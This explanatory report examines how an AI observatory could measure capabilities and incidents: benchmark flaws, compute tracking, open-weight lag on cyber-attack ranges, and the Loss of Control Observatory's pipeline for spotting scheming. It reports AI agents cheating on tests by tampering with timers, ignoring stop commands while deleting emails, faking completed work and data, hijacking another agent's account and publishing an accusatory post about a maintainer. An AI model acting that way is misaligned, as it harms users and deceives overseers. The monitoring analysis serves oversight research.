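Saturated benchmarks can put models in the wrong order. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a high school mathematics test and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. But on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. An observatory should decide in advance the score at which it will retire a test, and introduce the next test before models reach that score. It should run both tests on the same models for a while so that it can link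 the old results to the new ones.

Tasks without a maximum score stay useful for longer as models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which volunteers had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One small pilot on one task can't support a national indicator, but a government could repeat the design with a task of its own choosing. The design measures what a person can do with the model's help, which is often the real concern. Its main drawback is that it takes eight hours of each volunteer's time.

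Faulty tasks are harder to notice than saturation. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in CAISI's tests, asks models to fix bugs in real software and checks the results automatically. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 of its 500 problems that models failed most often. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. CAISI still included the benchmark in its overall score in July.

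Before adopting a benchmark, an observatory should pay specialists to attempt a sample of its tasks and inspect the ones that every model fails. These tasks tend to include the ones with faulty checks, because a check that rejects correct answers produces the same results as a very hard problem. Small offices could share this work. Britain has given £10.5 million to a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. The centre is meant to help companies develop tools for checking that AI is safe and effective, but auditing benchmarks would also suit a laboratory that specialises in measurement.

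The software around a model can affect its test results as much as the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

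Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they have different uses. An observatory needs tests with the standard software to compare models fairly and track them over time. It also needs tests with the best available software to judge what a determined user could achieve, so the higher score is more relevant for a dangerous capability. The observatory should publish both scores and name the software used for each. If it can run only one test, it should use the standard software and warn readers that the true capability may be higher.

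Models also cheat on tests. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster may tamper with the clock that times it. METR looks for cheating in its runs using keyword searches and other AI models, and several people then review the suspicious runs. In June 2026 it published three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it treated cheating, and it considered none of them robust. Testers can count a run with cheating as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and each choice can be defended. Counting it as a failure is right if the aim is to measure honest work, but a model that gets around the rules may be showing a skill that an attacker wants.

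The observatory should choose its main rule before it sees the results, and publish the figures under the other rules too. If the figures differ widely, it should report that it has no reliable estimate. It should also count the dishonest runs separately, since they are evidence of what the model tends to do.

Finally, developers may work towards the published score. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's time horizons. A company has good commercial reasons to train its models on tasks similar to the benchmark's, and its models could then improve more on the benchmark than elsewhere, though the article doesn't prove that either company does this. Companies can also advertise only the tests on which their models do best. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks it used to compare V4 Pro with two-month-old rivals.

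CAISI's remedy was to fix its list of benchmarks in advance and keep some tasks private. Those tasks don't stay secret, however, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's computers. When METR runs its private tasks on open-weight models, it requires the hosting companies to keep no data. An observatory could ask developers for the same promise, and hold back some tasks in case somebody breaks it. It should publish tasks once it retires them, so that outsiders can check past scores.

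Real work is a useful check on all of these measures, because it is harder to train for. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own office (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead its Capabilities Index. A public safety agency could do something similar with last year's routine work. For example, it could ask each new model to draft a flood plan and have an experienced planner mark it without knowing who wrote it.

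## Tracking computing power and the spread of capabilities

Test scores cover only existing models. A public safety agency also wants to know roughly what developers could build in a year or two, and when a dangerous capability will reach people no company can supervise. Tracking computing power helps with the first question, because developers train leading models on huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an observatory that spots construction early may have more than a year's notice. For the spread of capabilities, the measure to track is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

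### Estimating the capacity of one data centre

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how much an outsider can work out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Find the site. Epoch's analysts start from company announcements, news, social media posts and commercial databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and for buildings like those the company has put up elsewhere. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, this way.
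2. Confirm what it is. An AI data centre has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse or factory seldom has all three.
3. Count the cooling equipment. Images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less are sharp enough for counting fans. One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across.
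4. Estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For the seven towers it gives 210.5 megawatts (MW).
5. Compare the result with permits. A permit for the site puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which by the industry's standard conversion is about 212 MW.
6. Work out how much electricity the computers use, and from that the number of chips.

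Step 6 needs two formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from things other than computers, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch assumes by default that a Google site at its peak draws 1.2 times as much electricity as its computing equipment alone, and that the cooling capacity lies between the equipment's draw and the whole site's. The computers in this building would therefore draw between about 175 and 210 MW. The equipment overhead, 1.74 for Google's chips, covers the processors, memory and networking that surround each AI chip. Epoch usually has to infer the type of chip from its estimates of what the company had bought by the previous quarter. It then converts the total into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

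Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s for the whole site. It projects 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s for the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity would grow to about four and a half times its earlier level, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. An observatory that tracked only megawatts would therefore miss most of the growth in computing capacity. The page also gives a capital cost of $9.0 billion, but Epoch calculates this by multiplying the power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so it is not an independent check on the power figure.

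Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Omaha, that means a range of about 170 to 330 MW. The chip estimate must be more uncertain, because it also depends on a guess about which chips Google installed. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, but this is a weak test because Epoch had tuned the model partly on those cases. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW for one building, which they rejected as unrealistic for its size.

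Company statements help most when they include the number of chips, because analysts can then calculate power directly and skip the cooling model. Crusoe, the builder of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, published both power and chip numbers in a report on its activities. Epoch collected six estimates for Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147. Permits for backup generators are another check, since companies often install enough to run the whole site. This is becoming less common at the largest AI sites, so an analyst who relied on generators alone would underestimate their power.

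This method doesn't work for many sites. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Local governments differ in what they publish, and permits describe plans that companies may change. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites are American. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images. A new observatory would have to hire or train someone who can tell a condenser from a cooling tower. It would do best to use Epoch's figures for American sites as they are and have that person work on sites in its own country, where officials know the local permit systems.

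### From a data centre to a model

Laws such as California's set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, so a government will want to turn chips into operations. There are two usual ways to estimate the number. If the developer has disclosed the model's size and its training data, then for most language models

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta, for example, disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and that it had trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the figure Meta itself reported. Developers of closed models usually keep these numbers secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the analyst has to start from the hardware:

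operations = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Epoch rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Google used the whole Omaha site for one training run, at an assumed 40% of peak speed, the run would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little over a week.

But an outsider can't tell whether Google did this. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from above in both cases. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, often under secret terms. A developer may also divide one training run among several sites. When Epoch AI introduced its database, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use chips equivalent to around 2.5 million H100s,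 nearly three times what it expects at Omaha in 2028.

The estimates are therefore upper limits on the computing power a company could use to train a model. They help predict when much larger training runs will become possible and help governments choose which developers to send written questions. They can't be used to decide whether a particular model falls under the law. If a site can pass the legal threshold in a week, its existence is little evidence of how much computing power a given model used, so the state has to get that figure from the developer.

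### How far behind open-weight models are

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

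To measure the lag, testers take a new open-weight model and look for the date when closed models first performed as well. For a July 2026 report, AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technical people who know little about security to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

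| Estimate | What the testers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, leading open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the October figure in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some of the scores behind it are based on only a few tests. The table can't reliably show whether the lag grew over the summer, because Epoch and AISI used different tests. AISI made a like-for-like comparison between its result and its own unpublished tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, in which the lag was 6 to 10 months.

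AISI's range describes the best open-weight model, and others were further behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models at hacking. But AISI estimates that a full-length run cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about seventy times for the price of one Claude run, and may care less about which model is better.

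AISI warns that its results support no inferences about capabilities other than cyber, so a health ministry worried that AI could help people make pathogens can't assume the four-to-seven-month lag applies. It can't rely on Epoch's general figure either, because that is an average over many subjects, and the lag in biology could be much shorter or longer. The ministry would need the same comparison on biology tests.

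This way of measuring the lag also covers only the levels that open-weight developers have already matched, so it can't show how long they will take to match higher ones. AISI makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose scores in April were among the largest jumps it had seen. In October, six months later, Mantell and Stewart put GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch's cyber index, still below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The best closed models had by then reached 171.

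### A forecast and its result

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (the figure in the title is for a later version of the model). Adding the lag of four to seven months given by AISI produces a simple forecast that an open-weight model would complete the attack between August and November 2026.

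On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed the attack once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 was not yet an open-weight model that day, but Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later released them. The lag was about three months, shorter than the forecast allowed.

Part of the problem is that AISI's lag compares average performance, whereas the forecast was for a first success, which can come from one lucky run. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The result also depends heavily on chance. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. With slightly worse luck, the testers would have reported a failure in July, and the forecast might have looked excellent in September. A better-defined event to forecast would be an average of, say,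 25 steps, or success in at least three out of ten attempts.

The window was also too narrow. "Four to seven months" is the spread between two kinds of test of one model, not a range meant to contain the next result with a particular probability. An official relying in April on AISI's older figure of 6 to 10 months would have done worse, expecting the event between October 2026 and February 2027. The measured lag had been shrinking, and an event that comes earlier than expected leaves hospitals unprepared, so it would have been sensible to start the window earlier.

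The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route through it. These results therefore don't mean that anyone with Kimi K3 can break into a hospital. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody gives it access and directs it to. They add that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

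The next event to forecast is the first time an open-weight model solves Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that this network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of a typical success at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the cost will deter few attackers once an open-weight model can do the same.

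The lag should be counted from September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, because AISI measures lags between releases. If the lag falls between the three months that Kimi K3 needed and the ten-month lag of 2025, an open-weight model would match the result between December 2026 and July 2027. Counting from the date of AISI's report would make the whole window three months later and overstate how much time defenders have. This forecast is illustrative and doesn't account for how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

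It is therefore unlikely to arrive as early as December, though Kimi K3 is a reason not to rule it out. Whoever checks the forecast will also have to use the same version of the test. Help Net Security notes that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. If AISI fixes the router, the test will become harder, and a later model's failure would not show that the lag had grown.

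### Who is exposed

How much harm a capability does when it spreads depends on how many organisations are exposed to it. Surveys of AI adoption measure one kind of exposure. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a large survey of firms with results every two weeks, began asking about AI in 2023. The share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, and has since risen well above that. The original question asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a clinic that used a chatbot only to draft letters could truthfully answer no. The headline figure also gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital chain, so an observatory should ask for results broken down by sector and weighted by employment.

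Adoption figures suggest how many organisations would suffer if a popular AI system failed or misbehaved. They are a poor guide to the risk of attack, because someone who has downloaded an AI model can use it against a hospital that has never bought an AI product. That risk depends on how long known flaws stay open. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes had become public but before users received the update. A ministry's patching deadline would not have helped, because hospitals could not yet install the update. To track this danger, an observatory should record both the days between a fix becoming public and the update reaching users, which software makers control, and the days that hospitals then take to install it.

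## Finding incidents in public reports

Test scores and chip counts indicate what AI systems could do, but evidence of how they behave in ordinary use usually starts with someone reporting odd behaviour. Last winter, for example, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. At least 112 posts on X described this one incident. An observatory has to find such reports, recognise when several describe the same event, and decide whether to believe them.

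### The existing collections

The largest collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD runs to give policymakers evidence about the harm AI does. It covers incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The cases come from news stories, and software labels each one with the industry, the people affected and the type of harm. By mid-2026 the monitor held over 14,000 entries, according to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*.

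An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor isn't always a single event. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is one "incident" based on press coverage of more than 300 cases. The AI-generated explanation for the label cites injury to people through cyberattacks, but the harm types listed beside it are "public interest" and "psychological". The OECD's software also classified as an incident a €158,000 fine that Italy's privacy authority imposed on the chatbot company Character.AI. Both entries are useful, but a monthly count of entries would largely measure press coverage, so it is safer for officials to use the monitor as a search tool and read the stories before counting anything.

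The AI Incident Database gives each event a number and files press reports about it under that number. By 21 September 2026, it had reached incident 1,697, and report numbers were close to 8,000. Anyone quoting its size should say whether they mean incidents or reports. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 new incidents from May through July, or about 49 a month. In the previous year's roundup, Atherton (2025) counted over sixty in June and July. These totals depend on when the editors add a case as well as when it happened.

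Both collections reflect what journalists choose to cover. A tracker at MIT, which uses a language model to reclassify the AI Incident Database, attributes around half of the reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. Journalists are more likely to report a faked video of a celebrity than a coding agent that overwrote a programmer's configuration file. The remedy is to collect accounts from the people affected as well as from the press.

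METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, draws mainly on tests and company documents. It lists 44 incidents in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each case for "overreach", which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and "deception", which is what it did to conceal this. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier.

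Both elements are present in 25 of the incidents, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. That conclusion covers only the incidents METR knows of, and METR says it can't rule out much worse ones that companies missed or didn't disclose.

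The catalogue is good for learning what kinds of misbehaviour exist, but not for estimating how common they are. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating, but included only those that looked most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the long documents the company publishes with its models. An observatory shouldn't use this kind of data to rank companies by their number of incidents, because a company that published less would look better.

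### How the Loss of Control Observatory works

The Loss of Control Observatory collects accounts of incidents from users themselves. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, runs it with funding from Britain's AISI. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the prototype and its first five months of results in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or user wants. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system is covert or misaligned, but not both.

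The pipeline has four stages:

1. **Collection.** A program searches X for posts that contain an AI term, such as "chatgpt", and either a word for misbehaviour or an expression of alarm. The post must also include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Most of the more than 1,000 keywords are variations on 175 base terms, which range from "without permission" and "gaslight" to words as broad as "problem". The expressions of alarm include "yikes" and a skull emoji. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 this produced 3,391,950 posts.
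2. **First screening.** A cheap language model rates each post's relevance to scheming as none, low, medium or high, with instructions to let doubtful posts through. It passed 183,420 and removed 94.6%.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and the text in its images, and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
4. **Incident analysis.** The researchers merge posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. They then study the trend and read the most serious or unusual cases.

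The 183,420 posts are posts with an image or link that a lenient filter marked as possibly relevant. The paper's summary describes them less precisely, as transcripts of conversations with AI systems.

The rubric measures how likely it is that an AI system schemed and how serious its behaviour was. The table condenses the definitions and shows how many incidents received each qualifying score.

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
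|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Irrelevant, or clearly an ordinary error, a joke or deliberate misuse | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim with no evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
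| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly at the threshold. If the observatory had required a score of 6, it would have counted 182 incidents. A small change in how strictly the model scores posts could therefore look like a large change in how many incidents are happening. An observatory that copies this method should rescore a fixed set of old posts whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

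With a single score, a trivial event with excellent evidence and an alarming one with a blurry screenshot can also both receive a 5. The observatory scores harm separately, from 0 to 6, but harm doesn't affect whether a case counts. METR's two scales also measure only the behaviour. An emergency service would want one grade for the strength of the evidence and another for how bad the event would be if the account were true, because a serious but doubtful report deserves a phone call and a trivial, certain one doesn't.

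### Removing duplicates

Software first grouped posts that described events in similar words, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, provided that their wording overlapped somewhat. This left 690. Finally the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts and corrected the obvious mistakes, which brought the total to 698. (Their list of software gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this "manual" review.)

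The review caught an important error. The software had treated six posts about Claude deleting data as a single incident, although they concerned different users and different files, from a database to a Downloads folder. Another correction is less convincing. It counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, but by the paper's own descriptions one post is a round-up and two are later reports of events already on the list. The first of the five incidents, the deletion of a company's database during a freeze on changes, appears to be one *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the collection began.

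These errors hardly affect a total of 698, and others may shift it in the opposite direction. But an incident's place in the trend depends on its date, so each record should include the date of the event as well as the date of the post. An old story that goes viral again would then raise the number of posts without adding an incident.

### What it found

Many of the incidents Shaffer Shane and colleagues found involved coding agents that ignored instructions or pretended to have done work. In one case, an assistant repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard fault and made up data to match. In another, an agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account to keep posting. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

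The only case to score 8 involved matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An AI agent proposed a change to the code, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't ask for anything of the kind. The case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh wrote his own account and the owner came forward.

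The researchers found no catastrophic incident, and most of the harm was small or easy to repair. The exceptions included an agent that deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' work and another that sent a stranger about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. The researchers caution that the most harmful cases are often the hardest to describe as scheming, because an agent that misreads an instruction can wipe a disk without pursuing any goal of its own.

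The observatory's name can therefore mislead. It counts any case with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour as a loss-of-control incident, and most of these are far less serious than an AI system that people can't bring back under control. In one recent example, from Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could have the place. A minister who hears that there were 300 losses of control in a month will think the incidents were more serious than most of them were.

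That monthly figure is for July 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which relays findings given to the Guardian, reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents that month, almost twice as many as in June. The claim of a record is hard to check, because the paper had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), published on 8 September, reports the centre's view that the last two months were the highest so far and that the share of more serious cases had grown. June's total must have been only a little over 150, so perhaps the centre meant July and August, or had revised its earlier counts, but the article gives no figures that would confirm either explanation.

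The early growth in incidents didn't continue at the same pace. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimated that incidents rose by about 47% a month over the five months they studied. At that rate, there would have been roughly 1,900 incidents in July. If an observatory had published that projection in March, its figure would have been about six times the actual number.

### How far to trust the classifier

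To check the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts, and the researchers compared nine language models with their combined judgement. They used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70, and agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined score was 0.77. The model therefore agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. Its result may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 52 posts to pick the best of the nine models.

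Kappa doesn't measure how many false incidents the classifier accepts or how many real ones it misses, and the paper gives neither rate. The 52 posts can't be used to estimate them, because the researchers chose those posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas real incidents are very rare among the posts the classifier normally processes. If it wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in 500 of the irrelevant posts that had passed the first screening, it would produce about 365 false reports, two-fifths of the 895. This rate is hypothetical, but a classifier with a respectable kappa could have it. The classifier also doesn't always follow its prompt, which says to give 0 to a post without a transcript. It counted at least one such post, about an agent that had published malicious software packages.

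One person could measure the false alarms by reading all 895 accepted posts, which would take about 75 hours at five minutes each. Missed reports are harder to measure. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen posts from those the classifier had rejected and found no real incidents, up to 0.3% of the rejected posts could still describe real incidents, or about 550 missed reports. Reviewers would learn more by concentrating on posts that scored 3 or 4, where most mistakes probably lie, and reading a smaller sample of the rest. They would also need to take a separate sample of the 3.2 million posts that the first screening removed.

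Even when the classifier reads a screenshot correctly, the screenshot may be forged. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tell the model to discount jokes, promotions and implausible claims, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They consider links to shared chatbot conversations impossible to fake, since the chatbot's own website displays them, but these links show only what the chatbot wrote. The usual evidence that an agent deleted files on somebody's computer is a screenshot, so the events that most concern an emergency service tend to have weaker proof.

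For serious cases, an analyst should ask the person who posted the report for the log files and ask the developer whether its records match. The paper cites a precedent for learning from reports that nobody can fully check: Britain's medicines regulator accepts unverified reports of side effects from patients through its Yellow Card scheme. The comparison is fair for spotting patterns, but an individual report needs more support before anyone acts on it.

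### The missing denominator

The paper's most quoted result is that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold. This increase might only reflect more talk about AI, so the researchers compared it with two other counts from the same platform.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
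| Incidents per 1,000 such posts | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9-fold |
| Posts with an AI term and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Incidents per 1,000 such posts | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.9-fold |

The paper's own ratios, calculated from daily figures, are 2.9 and 3.5. Statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation for the rise. After adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post, the researchers still found growth equivalent to about 27% a month. So discussion alone doesn't explain the increase, to the extent that these counts measure discussion.

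But neither 4.9 nor 2.9 describes how often AI systems misbehave when people use them. The number of incidents that the observatory counts is roughly

uses × incidents per use × share that users post on X × share that the pipeline catches

and only the second factor is a rate per use. If people ran three times as many agent sessions in March as in October, and were 1.6 times as likely to post about a bad one, the count would rise 4.8-fold without any change in the systems' behaviour. If the number of sessions grew sixfold and nothing else but behaviour changed, a 4.9-fold rise would mean that misbehaviour per session had fallen by about 18%. These growth figures are invented, but the period did include the release of OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running agents, and of several models built for such work.

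Dividing by the number of posts about scheming adjusts, at best, for public interest in the subject. It may adjust too much, because incidents generate discussion. When one user's emails disappear and a hundred people comment, those comments add to the denominator. The 2.9-fold figure is therefore not a reliable minimum for the growth in misbehaviour.

Calculating a true incident rate requires a count of the occasions on which a system could have misbehaved, including those on which it didn't. Developers hold this information. For each version of a product, they would have to supply the number of sessions, what the agents had permission to do, and how many incidents were found by checking a random sample. California's mandatory incident reports wouldn't provide this information because they cover only the most serious events, not ordinary use. An observatory can still ask developers for it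 in writing.

Without their help, the observatory could recruit a panel of programmers. Suppose 1,000 programmers each recorded 50 agent sessions a month and noted every time an agent ignored an instruction or lied about its work. If this happened once in 1,000 sessions, the panel would record about 50 cases a month, though chance alone could move the total between roughly 37 and 66. The observatory would notice a doubling within a month, but would need much longer to notice a 20% rise. The panel would miss whatever its members failed to notice, but its records would show whether a jump in posts on X came from more misbehaviour or more use, which searching X cannot do.

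### One platform and many strangers' posts

The observatory collects posts only from X, whose users are disproportionately technology professionals. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. Nurses and teachers also use AI systems, but they may not realise that a strange answer is worth reporting, and confidentiality may prevent them from sharing it. The base search terms are in English, so a government in Lisbon or Jakarta would have to write and test its own list. Relying on X also makes the observatory depend on the decisions of one company, whose owner, Elon Musk, also controls the company that makes Grok.

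Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest adding Reddit and GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A second source would also help to estimate how many incidents the first one misses. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Similarly, if an observatory found 300 incidents on X in a month and 100 on GitHub, including ten that were also on X, the estimated total would be 300 × 100 / 10 = 3,000. People who post on one site often post on the other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out the kinds of incident that nobody would post about.

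To protect privacy, the observatory removed usernames, display names and user IDs before anyone reviewed the posts, and used only language models that don't keep the text for training. The paper defends collecting the posts on the grounds that people had shared them publicly to draw attention to a problem. That is true of somebody who posts a screenshot of an agent deleting files, but not of most of the 3.4 million posts in the first collection, which the program gathered because they mentioned AI alongside a word like "plan" and contained a picture. The observatory collected nearly 5,000 posts for every incident it found. A think tank can perhaps defend that more easily than a government can, and a public body should delete posts that fail the first screening within days, except for the random sample it needs to measure how many incidents the screening misses.

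An observatory should handle two details more carefully than the paper does. The researchers removed account names but published post identification numbers and links, which let readers check the evidence but also find the accounts. An observatory could ask users for permission before linking to their posts, and paraphrase the posts of those who refuse. The researchers also instruct the scoring model to discount posts by users who seem paranoid or psychotic, and to flag those posts. In a government's files, that flag would be a guess about the mental health of a named or traceable person. The observatory should delete the flag once it has the score, and a person should review those posts before anyone dismisses them, because chatbots encouraging delusions are one of the harms in the data.

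### Twelve traces and who can see them

A misbehaving system might leave traces other than posts by users. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cyber defence and the investigation of weapons programmes, and ranked twelve traces by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. The last column below is inferred from the paper's descriptions.

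| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High | Anyone, once a user posts them |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task required | High | High | The user or operator |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Cloud and network companies |
| A plausible explanation that doesn't match the system's actions | Medium | High | An operator who keeps logs |
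| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low, but high with regulatory access | High | Hosting companies, and partly anyone |
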